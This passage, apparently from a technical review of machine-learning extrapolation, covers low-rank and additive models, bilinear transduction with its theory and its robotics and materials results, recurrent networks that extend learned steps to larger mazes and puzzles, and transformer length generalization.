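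The opposite mistake is possible even when the task meets all three conditions. Suppose the true answer is 1 everywhere, which needs only one dimension, but the network uses two. It can assign (1, 0) to everything in the first groups and (1, 1) to everything in the second. The inner product is then 1 in the covered blocks and 2 in the fourth. So a low-rank task isn't enough, and training must also avoid spare dimensions. (The same assumption can help with a single out-of-range input if one first splits it into a training example and a difference.)

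### When the rank is only approximately low

Real tables are rarely exactly low-rank. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables of decreasing strength, and these strengths are its singular values. If a table has rank r, all its singular values after the first r are zero. In real data, they usually decrease gradually.

Earlier guarantees for missing blocks required an exact low rank or a sharp drop in strength. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the i-th strength to fall in proportion to 1/i^(1+γ), for some positive γ. They still have to cut off the weak directions, which is delicate when neighbouring strengths are close. If the strengths are 1/i², for example, the tenth is 0.0100 and the eleventh is 0.0083. The absolute gap is only 0.0017, but the gap relative to the tenth strength is 17%. They prove that if the errors in the table are small enough, the cutoff magnifies them by a factor that depends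 on the relative gap.

One-stage training fixes the number of dimensions r and minimises the squared error on the labelled data. The part of the error bound that comes from cutting off weak directions is then of order r^(6−2γ), so doubling r divides it by four when γ = 4 but multiplies it by four when γ = 2. The guarantee is therefore useful only if γ is above 3, which means that strengths fall faster than 1/i⁴. The theorem also assumes that the weakest direction in the learned vectors is not much weaker than the corresponding true one, which Simchowitz and colleagues could ensure only in special cases.

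Their two-stage method works for any positive γ:

1. Train a predictor with many more dimensions than necessary.
2. Use unlabelled pairs from the known corner to measure the strength of each direction, and cut off the weak ones at a point with a clear relative gap.
3. Train a smaller predictor to match both the original labels and the reduced predictor's outputs on the corner.

With enough data, the error approaches zero as the number of retained dimensions grows. The unlabelled pairs come from a block that training already covers, so the method needs no examples from the fourth block. However, the developer must know which block can serve as the corner. The paper's main text gives proofs for the method but no experiments.

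### Sums of separate parts

A simpler assumption is that the answer is a sum of one number for each part. For the table with 1, 2 and 3, this gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 for the missing entry, whereas the rank-one assumption gave 6. The three known entries fit both assumptions exactly.

Additive tables have rank at most two, but they need less coverage than other tables of that rank. One complete row and one complete column determine every other entry. Each missing entry is the sum of the known entries in its row and column, minus the corner entry where the complete row and column meet. This calculation involves no division, so it still works when the corner entry is zero. For example, if the corner entry is 0 and the other two entries are 0 and 3, the missing entry is 0 + 3 − 0 = 3.

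*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) extends this to continuous features. Its model is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each function can have any shape and each xᵢ can be a small group of features. Only features in the same group can interact.

Each group's own distribution must stay about the same between training and testing, while the combinations can change much more. The features' covariance must also be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is close to a linear combination of the others. If every heavy parcel in the data went abroad and every light one stayed in the country, nobody could separate the effect of weight on shipping cost from the effect of distance.

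The sum can also describe how likely an input is instead of the label itself. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, consider photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. They assume that the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background, plus a constant for each combination. If the training set lacks waterbirds on land, the probability of an image in that group is proportional to

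p(image | waterbird, water) · p(image | landbird, land) / p(image | landbird, water).

This is the same calculation as 2 × 3 / 1, done separately for every image. The theory assumes that every image has nonzero probability in every group, which prevents division by zero.

Mahajan and colleagues also determine which new combinations a model can extrapolate to from a given training set. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones marking its attributes. A model can extrapolate to a new combination if its list is a weighted sum of the training lists, with weights that add up to 1 and can be negative. For waterbirds on land, the weights are 1, 1 and −1. They prove that this assumption cannot guarantee extrapolation to any other combination.

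Five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, but 46 are enough to extrapolate to the rest: a baseline and the 45 combinations that differ from it in one attribute. An ordinary classifier would give every unseen combination a probability of zero. Mahajan and colleagues' method trains the separate terms and then corrects the constants for the new combinations. It was more robust than earlier methods on benchmark datasets.

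Some theories place weaker requirements on the training data because they assume that the unfamiliar part of an input doesn't affect its label, just as a cow on the moon is still a cow. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* that a model can then recover the part that determines the label under certain conditions. The change can be arbitrarily large if it affects only a few pixels. If it can affect every pixel, as a new camera angle does, it must be moderate and the classes must be easy to tell apart.

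Other work considers models built from separate parts more generally. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, derive sufficient conditions on only the support of the training data and the model's architecture. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition, with a computer-checked proof. It requires the model's structure to match how the task is composed, much as in algorithmic alignment. Each part must also carry enough information to fit the training data unambiguously, and no redundant information. The spare dimension that turned 1 into 2 shows what can go wrong when a part carries more than it needs.

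### Learning an interaction from one variable at a time

Additive models leave out interactions, and data that change one variable at a time seem to contain no information about them. Consider

e^x₁ + e^x₂ − 1 and e^(x₁+x₂).

The two functions are equal whenever x₁ or x₂ is zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 2, the first is 13.8 and the second is 54.6. If every training example has one variable at zero, both functions fit the average outcomes equally well.

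Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, get round this by using the random variation in the outcomes. Suppose the outcome is e^(x₁+x₂+ε), where ε is noise. The noise affects the outcome in the same way as a small random change in x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 multiplies the spread of the outcomes by 7.4, which shows how a further increase in the exponent would change the outcome. If the noise were added after the exponential, the spread would be the same everywhere and would not show this effect.

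Their full model is

Y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gₖ( βₖ·x + hₖ(ε) ).

The first sum is an ordinary additive model. In the second, each gₖ is a curve applied to a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. Training matches the whole distribution of outcomes at each input instead of only the average. The training data must cover each variable's full range while the others stay at a baseline. Šola and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, this determines the distribution of outcomes for every combination of values within those ranges.

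The conditions are restrictive. The total interaction must always rise with ε, and different interactions must involve different sets of variables. The main theorem requires curves built from exponentials and polynomials, but not from polynomials alone. This rules out the simplest interaction, x₁·x₂, because it equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂², which uses only quadratic curves. If the noise is mostly measurement error, it enters after the curve and carries no information about the interaction. The neural network used in practice doesn't enforce all of these conditions.

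### Testing the assumption on real data

Simchowitz and colleagues, citing Udell and Townsend (2019), call it widely accepted that real data are approximately low-rank. But the low rank of a complete table is only indirect evidence about a table with a missing block.

The known blocks can refute the assumption. Epperly and colleagues restate an older result that the rank of the whole table is at least

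rank of the top rows + rank of the left columns − rank of the corner.

If the known entries of a two-by-two matrix are 0, 2 and 3, with 0 diagonally opposite the missing entry, the lowest possible rank is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so rank one is impossible. If the 0 is replaced by 1, the lowest possible rank is 1. A rank-one matrix would then have 6 as the missing entry, but the true value could still be 60. Another check is to hide part of the known data and predict it, but this can't detect an effect that occurs only in the missing fourth block.

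Drug combinations are a natural test because two drugs together can have an effect that neither has alone. When the training data contain only single drugs, the known corner for any pair is one entry, the result with no drug, so its rank can't exceed one. Suppose one drug leaves 50% of cancer cells alive and another leaves 40%. Rank one predicts that 20% survive both, while an additive model predicts −10%, which is impossible. If the drugs reinforce each other and only 5% survive, nothing in the single-drug averages would show it. The same problem arises in materials with Sevi and Laulainen's product term for two elements that never share a compound.

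Šola and colleagues tested their method on two large collections of such experiments, training on single drugs and predicting combinations. The table gives the mean squared error, with outcomes scaled by the standard deviation of the training labels.

| Model | O'Neil (38 drugs) | ALMANAC (101 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Šola and colleagues | 1.045 | 0.820 |
| Additive neural network | 1.675 | 0.731 |
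| Ordinary MLP | 2.519 | 0.807 |

Allowing interactions reduced the error on the O'Neil data by more than a third compared with the additive network, but the additive network was better on ALMANAC. Even the improved O'Neil result isn't very accurate, since a mean squared error of 1.045 means a typical error of about one standard deviation of the training labels.

They also predicted how well small neural networks would perform under different training settings. They trained on examples that varied five settings one at a time, only 39 per task, and tested on examples that changed several settings at once. Their method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, though on three of those its lead was smaller than its own variation between runs. On the eighth, a model without the separate additive part had about half the error of their method.

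Šola and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from one-variable data alone whether the number of interaction terms is right. They recommend checking predictions on a test set, which must include some measured combinations for this purpose.

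## Turning out-of-range inputs into unseen combinations

The courier company has no data on 15 kg parcels, but it has carried 8 kg parcels and pairs of parcels that differ by 7 kg, such as 1 kg and 8 kg. If the company describes each parcel by a starting weight and a difference, a 15 kg parcel is 8 kg plus 7 kg. Both values appear in its data, though never together, so the out-of-range parcel becomes an unseen combination, and low-rank structure may determine its price.

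Netanyahu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called bilinear transduction. The known example, here the 8 kg parcel, is the anchor. For an input x and an anchor x′, the prediction is

h(x) = f(x − x′) · g(x′),

where f and g are networks that each output a vector of r numbers. This is a bilinear predictor whose two inputs are the difference and the anchor. The method works as follows.

1. Take every ordered pair of training examples i and j, with inputs xᵢ and xⱼ. Train f and g so that f(xᵢ − xⱼ)·g(xⱼ) is close to the label yᵢ.
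2. For a new input x, list the possible anchors. A training input xⱼ qualifies if x − xⱼ is within a distance ρ of some difference between two training inputs.
3. Pick one of these anchors at random and output f(x − xⱼ)·g(xⱼ).

A thousand training examples give 999,000 pairs. None of these steps uses the anchor's label as an input, so g has to learn whatever matters about the anchor.

### The rank of a curve

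The low-rank assumption now concerns how the answer depends on the anchor a and the difference d. For the target x²,

(a + d)² = a²·1 + 2a·d + 1·d².

This is the inner product of (a², 2a, 1) and (1, d, d²), so the rank is at most three. A small table shows that it can't be lower:

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| a = 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

This three-by-three table has rank three because its determinant is −8, not zero. More generally, a polynomial of degree k has rank k + 1. A sine wave has rank two, because sin(a + d) = sin a · cos d + cos a · sin d.

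So two or three dimensions are enough, in principle, to extrapolate curves that an ordinary ReLU network can't. The designer only has to supply a way to subtract one input from another, not the formula.

### The guarantee

The theorem for bilinear transduction makes three assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The differences fall into two groups, and so do the anchors. Training covers three of the four pairings, as in the missing-block problem. More exactly, each group has its own distribution. The three covered pairings together have at most κ times the training density, and the test density is at most κ times that of all four together.
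- **Low rank.** The true answer is f\*(x − x′)·g\*(x′) for every anchor that the method may use, where f\* and g\* are vectors of r numbers. The answer never exceeds M in size.
- **No missing directions.** In the covered corner, where the first group of differences meets the first group of anchors, the true vectors extend in all r directions. A number σ measures the weakest of these. Its square is the product of two quantities, one for f\* and one for g\*, each being the mean square of the vectors' component in their weakest direction.

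If the loss is the squared error and the training risk (averaged over pairs) is at most σ²/(4κ), then

test risk ≤ κ² · (1 + 64·M⁴/σ⁴) × training risk.

(The main text of the paper defines σ² as the smaller of the two quantities, but the proof in the appendix uses their product.)

This has the same form as the guarantee for a shift within the support, but its factor is much larger. The three covered pairings have a total probability of 3, while the training distribution has a total of 1, so κ is at least 3. Since σ can't exceed M, the factor is at least 9 × 65 = 585. Halving σ multiplies the factor's main term by 16.

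The theorem also requires the network's number of dimensions, r, to equal the true rank. If r is larger, some direction is empty, so σ is zero and the bound is infinite.

### Why the method stops after one training width

Suppose the training inputs fill the interval [0, 1], so differences between them run from −1 to 1. A test point 1 + e needs an anchor a and a difference d = 1 + e − a. The difference can't exceed 1, so the anchor must be at least e. No anchor works for a test point above 2, because even the largest training input would need a difference above 1.

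The covered corner also disappears at 2, but it shrinks gradually on the way there. Let its anchors run from a₁ to a₂ and its differences from d₁ to d₂. The coverage assumption then has three consequences:

- Training must have paired the difference d with every anchor in the corner. This requires a₂ + d ≤ 1, or a₂ ≤ a − e.
- Training must have paired the anchor a with every difference in the corner. This requires d₂ ≤ 1 − a.
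- Training must have covered the corner itself, which requires a₁ + d₁ ≥ 0.

The lengths of the two ranges therefore add up to

(a₂ + d₂) − (a₁ + d₁) ≤ (a − e) + (1 − a) − 0 = 1 − e.

The anchor cancels out, so no choice of anchor can provide more room than this. If the anchor and the difference are equal, the two ranges can share the room evenly:

| Test point | Anchor and difference | Anchors in the corner | Differences in the corner |
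|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 + 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 1 + 1 | only 0 | only 0 |

An experiment by Netanyahu and colleagues also showed the limit. They trained a model on a repeating function and tested it increasingly far outside the training range. Its predictions stayed accurate for a distance of about the width of the training range, then failed.

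The theorem suggests that accuracy could fade earlier, because the true vectors hardly change over a short range, which makes σ small. A repeating function is a favourable case. If the pattern repeats every 3 units and the training range is 20 units wide, both ranges in the corner can still contain a full repetition for test points up to 14 units outside the training range.

The theorem does not cover the algorithm's random choice among all qualifying anchors. For the test point 1.2, the anchors and the differences both range from 0.2 to 1. In training, a difference of 1 was paired only with the anchor 0, so the corner has no width. Restricting the choice to anchors near 0.6 would solve this.

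### Repeating functions and a polynomial

Most of the paper's one-dimensional tests used training inputs from 20 to 40 and test inputs from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50, half the training range's width on either side. Bilinear transduction accurately continued a sawtooth and a periodic function with mixed periods. Ordinary networks fitted the training points but failed outside the training range, even with periodic activations.

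The method also worked on functions that don't simply repeat. One repeats a pattern every 3 units while rising by a fixed amount each time. In another, the pattern itself grows. After m complete repetitions, its height at position t within the pattern is m·s(t), where s is the basic shape. Moving n repetitions further gives

(m + n)·s(t) = m·s(t)·1 + s(t)·n,

so for such shifts the rank is only two. A network with built-in equivariance, which handles the function with the fixed rise, failed on this one.

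Results on a polynomial were much weaker. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the difference to the symmetries of periodic functions, which produce low-rank structure, but high rank is unlikely to explain it. Their polynomial has leading term x⁸ and roots at −1.75, −1, −0.7, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5, and they trained on inputs from −1 to 1 and tested out to −1.6 and 1.6. Because its degree is 8, its rank is nine. The paper's grasping and robotics networks used 32 dimensions. The paper doesn't report the number used for one-dimensional functions, but with nine or more the network could represent the polynomial's structure exactly. The method also extrapolated the sawtooth well, even though the sawtooth has infinite rank because no finite number of dimensions reproduces its sharp corners.

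Coverage is also an unlikely cause. The training range is 2 wide, and the test points lie at most 0.6 outside it, or 0.3 times its width. Some test points for the periodic functions lie farther out.

The more likely cause is poor conditioning, meaning that tiny errors inside the training range become large ones outside it. The Chebyshev polynomial T₈, which also has degree 8, stays between −1 and 1 on the training range but reaches about 2,170 at x = 1.6. Adding 0.001·T₈ to the target changes each training label by at most 0.001, but it changes the value at x = 1.6 by about 2.2, where the true value is 2.6. Both versions have rank nine, so the low-rank assumption doesn't rule out either one. A network would have to fit the training data far more accurately than 0.001 to tell them apart.

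The same problem makes the theorem's bound useless here. For the test point 1.6, the two ranges in the corner total at most 1.4 in length, so at least one is no longer than 0.7. On an interval that short, a polynomial of degree 7 can match x⁸ to within about 0.000002. The ninth direction is therefore almost absent from the corner, σ is at most about 0.000002, and the factor in the bound exceeds 10²⁰. The sawtooth has infinitely many directions, but they do less harm because most of them are weak everywhere, including outside the training range.

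### Grasping and robot control

Netanyahu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robotics problems. In the grasping task, a network predicted where a robot should grip a mug, bottle or teapot that had been turned, moved and resized. The network received each object's shape as 12 numbers. Training used sizes from 0.7 to 1.3 times the original, and testing used 1.3 to 1.6, along with new angles and positions.

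The other tasks used imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's actions. A robot arm had to reach a target or push an object to it, and a robot hand with 30 controls had to carry a ball to a target. In these tasks, the test targets were on the opposite side from the training targets. In the slider task, the robot had to strike a ball so that it stopped at a fixed place. The balls had masses of 60 to 130 in training and 5 to 15 in testing. For all the imitation tasks, the method picked a whole demonstration as its anchor and adapted the actions step by step.

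The table gives average errors outside the training range. "Unstructured transduction" feeds the same anchor and difference into one ordinary network, without the inner product.

| Task | Linear model | Ordinary network | Unstructured transduction | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp: mug | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Grasp: bottle | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Grasp: teapot | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 0.022 |
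| Grasp: all three | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reach | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Slider | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

Most of the improvement came from the inner product. Rewriting the input as an anchor and a difference was not enough by itself, and unstructured transduction was sometimes worse than the ordinary network. Bilinear transduction came close to the expert's error of 0.012 on pushing, but with the robot hand its error was still about four times the expert's. Every test stayed within one training width.

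The averages cover several network sizes, so they partly measure how sensitive each method is to its settings. Adding a layer of sine functions reduced the ordinary network's slider error to 0.151, about the same as bilinear transduction without that layer. A linear model matched bilinear transduction on reaching, and did about as well on grasping when only an object's angle or only its size changed.

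The result for all three objects relied on knowing which objects were of the same kind. The difference between two mugs has a simple relation to their grip points, but the difference between a mug and a teapot may not. Including such mixed pairs can destroy the low rank, so the main experiment paired only objects of the same kind during training. In a separate comparison, this restriction gave an error of 0.027, while pairing all objects with each other gave 0.068. Using 600 labelled pairs to learn which pairs to include reduced the error to 0.024.

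### Materials with unusually high values

Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, applied the method to practical searches, such as a chemist's search for a material stiffer than any known example. For each property, they held out the 5% of materials or molecules with the highest values. They used a random 5% of the rest to measure accuracy within the training range and trained on what remained.

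The inputs were numbers describing a material's chemical elements or a molecule's structure. Training used only pairs in which the anchor had the lower value. To predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, for instance, the method used BiHoPd as its anchor. The difference between these two compounds resembled that between B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, which were both in the training set.

The study compared bilinear transduction with three other models on each of 12 properties of solids and 4 of molecules. Bilinear transduction had the lowest average error on the held-out values for 14 of the 16 properties, though several of its leads were smaller than the standard error.

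Segal and colleagues also measured precision, which is closer to how a chemist would use the predictions. They mixed held-out and ordinary items in equal numbers and selected the 30% with the highest values predicted by each model. Precision is the share of selected items that are correct, with each wrongly selected ordinary item counted 19 times to reflect how common ordinary items really are. The table shows eight of the properties. Errors are comparable only within a row, because the properties have different units and thermal conductivity is on a logarithmic scale. "Best other" is the best of the three other models on that measure.

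| Property | Error, best other | Error, bilinear | Precision, best other | Precision, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (Materials Project) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Shear modulus (Materials Project) | 65.3 | 63.2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Yield strength of steels | 731 | 591 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Band gap (AFLOW) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Thermal conductivity | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
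| Elastic anisotropy | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Hydration energy of molecules | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Solubility of molecules | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Precision did not improve for 6 of the 16 properties. Where it did improve, the model had sometimes only learned to rank materials. For yield strength, two thirds of its picks were right by this measure, but it identified none of the held-out steels as outside the training range. For hydration energy, it identified 78% of the held-out molecules, compared with 6% for the next best model.

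Inside the training range, bilinear transduction was less accurate than CrabNet, one of the other models, on all 12 properties of solids. For yield strength, CrabNet's error was a third as large (52 against 156). Someone screening new materials would therefore want CrabNet for materials whose values fall inside the training range and bilinear transduction for those outside it, but would not know in advance which are which. The errors on the six AFLOW properties may be slightly too low, because they are the best held-out results from a search over network settings, though the results varied little with those settings.

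Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee "may not fully apply". The theorem concerns inputs outside the training range, but they selected their test materials by property value, and a material with record stiffness can be made of familiar elements in familiar proportions. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning* (2025) found that most tests of this kind on materials measure interpolation, because the test materials lie in regions that the training data cover well. Segal and colleagues' results are good evidence that the method helps to find extreme values, but weaker evidence that it does so by the mechanism in the theorem.

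### Choosing anchors and differences

*Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) independently tested the idea in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from recorded data without trying any actions itself. The system splits each state of a simulated walking robot into an anchor and a difference. It finds the anchor using a second trained network, which proposes a few imagined moves from the current state back towards familiar states.

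They added this to four existing algorithms and averaged the scores over up to 12 tasks. All four averages rose a little, from 61.6 to 64.0, 77.0 to 77.3, 67.2 to 70.1 and 70.6 to 74.8. Their version also passes the inner product through another small network, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

When Song and colleagues replaced the learned anchors with an adapted form of the original selection rule, the first algorithm's average score fell to 48.4, well below its score without any anchors. On one task, the score dropped from 95.0 to 15.8. The test isn't quite fair to the original rule, because the adapted version considered only 30 random candidates at a time to keep the amount of computation equal. The states consist of 11 or 17 numbers, so there may be no familiar difference among so few candidates. The computation needed to compare every candidate with every training difference grows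 quickly with the size of the dataset.

The method also depends on what subtraction means for the inputs. Suppose again that the target is x² and the training inputs lie between 1 and 2. With ordinary differences, the rank is three and the method can reach at most x = 3. If the inputs are logarithms, a difference between two of them represents a ratio, and

(a · c)² = a² · c²

for an anchor a and a ratio c. The rank is now one, and the limit moves to x = 4, because the training inputs contain ratios of up to 2. Logarithms would make a sine wave harder, since multiplying the input changes the wave's frequency. So the choice of representation again requires some knowledge of the target, as it did with feature maps, although a designer who chooses poorly may only raise the rank.

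For images, subtracting pixel values rarely gives a meaningful difference. *Representation Learning for Extrapolation via Bilinear Transduction* (Spiride, 2024) proposes applying the method to learned representations. The representation would have to turn similar changes into similar differences, even for images outside the training range. The training data must also contain changes of the same kind and size as those needed at test time. To extrapolate from easy problems to hard ones, someone must first define how an easy problem differs from a hard one, and then find equally large differences among the easy problems.

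## Repeating a learned step to solve longer problems

Adding two numbers by hand means repeating one step, which is to add a column, write a digit and carry. Adding 100-digit numbers takes more repetitions than adding 3-digit numbers, but the step is the same. If hard problems differ from easy ones only in the number of repetitions, a network that has learned the step can solve the hard ones by running for longer. The shortest-path networks with a proven K-step guarantee also rely on this assumption, because they have to run repeatedly to find longer routes.

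### How errors compound

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of getting all L steps right is

(1 − ε)^L ≈ e^(−εL).

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 90% of answers are right after 100 steps, but only 37% after 1,000. Getting 90% of the 1,000-step answers right requires an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

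In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain why small language models fail on long puzzles. They trained models to predict the next move in puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. In Block World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the best model solved 97% of new puzzles of the training sizes and 81% of the larger ones.

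Compounding errors explain only a small part of that drop. Solutions averaged about six moves at the training sizes and nine at the larger sizes. An error rate of 0.5% per move accounts for the 97% solved at the training sizes, but at that rate the model would have solved 96% of the larger puzzles. It solved only 81%, which implies an error rate of about 2.4% per move, so the step itself became less reliable on larger puzzles.

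The same model solved none of the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where a solution with N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves. It already failed with two discs, which take three moves, so compounding is not the main reason here either. It had only about 33 puzzles to learn from and probably never learned the step.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that later steps never repair errors. Suppose that at each step a correct state goes wrong with probability 0.1%, and a wrong state recovers with probability 10%. The share of wrong states then levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, however many steps the network takes. A network that can repair errors could therefore stay mostly correct for thousands of steps without a very low error rate per step.

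### Mazes, prefix sums and chess puzzles

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues tested whether running a network for longer helps it solve harder problems. Their networks turn the input into internal features, apply the same block of four layers repeatedly, and convert the result into an answer. They trained the networks on easy problems with a fixed number of repetitions, then tested them on harder ones with more.

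One task was to compute prefix sums, which here means marking each position in a string of bits with 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answer is 1, 1, 0, 1. After training on 32-bit strings, the networks solved 25–35% of 40-bit strings with roughly the number of repetitions used in training, but more than 90% of longer strings with extra repetitions. Ordinary networks with up to 528 separate layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings.

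In the maze task, the networks had to mark the shortest path through a picture of a maze. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of 13×13 mazes. With five extra repetitions, they solved more than 70%. The gains were smaller on chess puzzles. There, the networks trained on 600,000 puzzles that people find easy, then had to find the best move in harder ones.

These networks could also run for too long. In one maze, the output was correct for two repetitions and then a few pixels changed. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore used the answer from the repetition with the highest confidence.

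Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called the problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the network the original problem again at every repetition. If φₜ stands for the features after t repetitions and x for the problem, the step changes from

φₜ₊₁ = r(φₜ) to φₜ₊₁ = r(φₜ, x).

If the features lose a detail of the maze, the network can restore it only with recall, which lets it use the input again.

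The second change, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of repetitions, treats the resulting features as a new, partly solved starting point, and adjusts the weights so that a further random number of repetitions leads to the right answer. The network therefore can't learn a routine that depends on a certain operation happening at, say, the fifth repetition.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings, while the earlier design solved none. On 59×59 mazes, networks with both changes averaged 97% accuracy, those with recall alone averaged 83%, and those without recall failed. Networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

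Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the networks could repair errors. They let a network solve one maze, then replaced its features with those from a different maze. With recall, the network went back to solving the maze in its input. It also recovered when they set all its features to zero. When they changed one bit of a prefix-sum problem that a network had already solved, the network corrected its answer. The correction took longer for bits near the start of the string, which affect more of the answer.

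### Mazes that are harder in other ways

The mazes in these experiments had no loops, and every route started at a dead end. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2026) varied both features as well as maze size. It tested the maze network of Bansal and colleagues and a second network, PI-Net, which looks for a state that stays the same when the step is repeated.

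The first network solved every maze of the original kind, up to 99×99, when given 3,000 repetitions. But on 9×9 mazes, the size it had trained on, its accuracy fell from 100% to 72% when the starting point could have more than one open neighbour, while PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%. Both networks also did much worse when the mazes contained loops, and extra repetitions did not help with either change.

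The errors on mazes with loops suggest that the first network had learned dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes. It blocks every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the finish, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each round shortens every dead end by one square, so a larger maze just needs more rounds. In a maze without loops, only the solution remains open. If there is a loop, it also remains open because it has no dead end.

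Like dead-end filling, the network left loops in its answers. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. The match isn't complete because dead-end filling works from any starting point and the network doesn't. Every maze in its training data started at a dead end, so it had no examples of other starts to learn from.

Adding even a few mazes with loops to the training set greatly improved average accuracy over all the test mazes, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. By contrast, training on random graphs of all densities worked best for finding shortest paths in graphs. Extrapolation likely got worse because dead-end filling fails on mazes with loops, and a method that works on them is harder to learn. Knutson and colleagues could not identify any algorithm in the retrained networks.

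Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their networks settle into a fixed point, a state that no longer changes as they keep running. Knutson and colleagues looked at repetitions 3,001 to 3,400 and found that the maze network usually alternated between two states. It did so on 79 of 100 mazes of size 9×9 and on 98 of 100 of size 59×59. It reached a fixed point on 15 of the smaller mazes and none of the larger ones.

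Both states gave the same correct path, so the alternation did no harm. PI-Net always reached a fixed point in these tests and was less accurate on large mazes. A network therefore doesn't have to stop changing to give the right answer, and a stopping rule that requires a fixed point might never end the run.

### Training with a critic

*DART* changes the training labels instead of the step. Standard training compares the network's output with one exact solution. DART adds random noise to that solution to produce slightly blurred versions, and trains a second network, the critic, to tell these from the first network's outputs. The first network learns both to match the exact solution and to get a high score from the critic. This is called adversarial training because the two networks compete, and it does not involve attacks on the network.

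The table compares this method with simpler ones, all using recall. The maze networks trained on 9×9 mazes and the chess networks on the easiest 500,000 puzzles.

| Training method | 31×31 mazes, after 300 repetitions | Harder chess puzzles, best repetition | Same puzzles, after 50 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Label smoothing | 98.2% | 79.3% | 0.1% |
| Blurred solutions, no critic | 59.6% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
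| Progressive | 75.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DART | 99.9% | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| DART and progressive | 98.7% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

DART was the most accurate method on mazes, but label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the wrong answers, came close. On chess, progressive training prevented overthinking, but recall alone and DART did not. Adding DART to progressive training made almost no difference.

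The maze comparison may also exaggerate DART's advantage. The 73.9% is an average of very different runs, one of which solved nearly every maze and another only 48%. Progressive training with recall scored 75% in this comparison, although Bansal and colleagues had reached 97% on much larger mazes with the same two techniques.

DART also raised the accuracy of a small recurrent Sudoku network trained on puzzles with 20% of the squares hidden. Accuracy rose from 95.5% to 96.0% on puzzles with 30% hidden, and from 32% to 38% with 50% hidden. More repetitions hardly helped. The researchers note that these networks have no explicit way to check a guess and go back, which hard Sudokus often require. Repeating the same refinement may not be enough for such problems.

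### Which tasks transformers can extend

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually have a fixed number of layers, but they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they can process longer texts than any in training. Their ability to stay correct on these longer texts, called length generalization, depends heavily on the task. For example, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, cite a finding that transformers trained to copy short strings can copy longer ones if no symbol repeats, but fail otherwise.

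Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture as an explanation in 2023. According to the conjecture, transformers extend a task to longer inputs if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. To copy a string without repeated symbols, a model can locate the last symbol it wrote in the input and write the symbol that follows. This simple rule is ambiguous when symbols repeat, because the last symbol written may appear in the input more than once.

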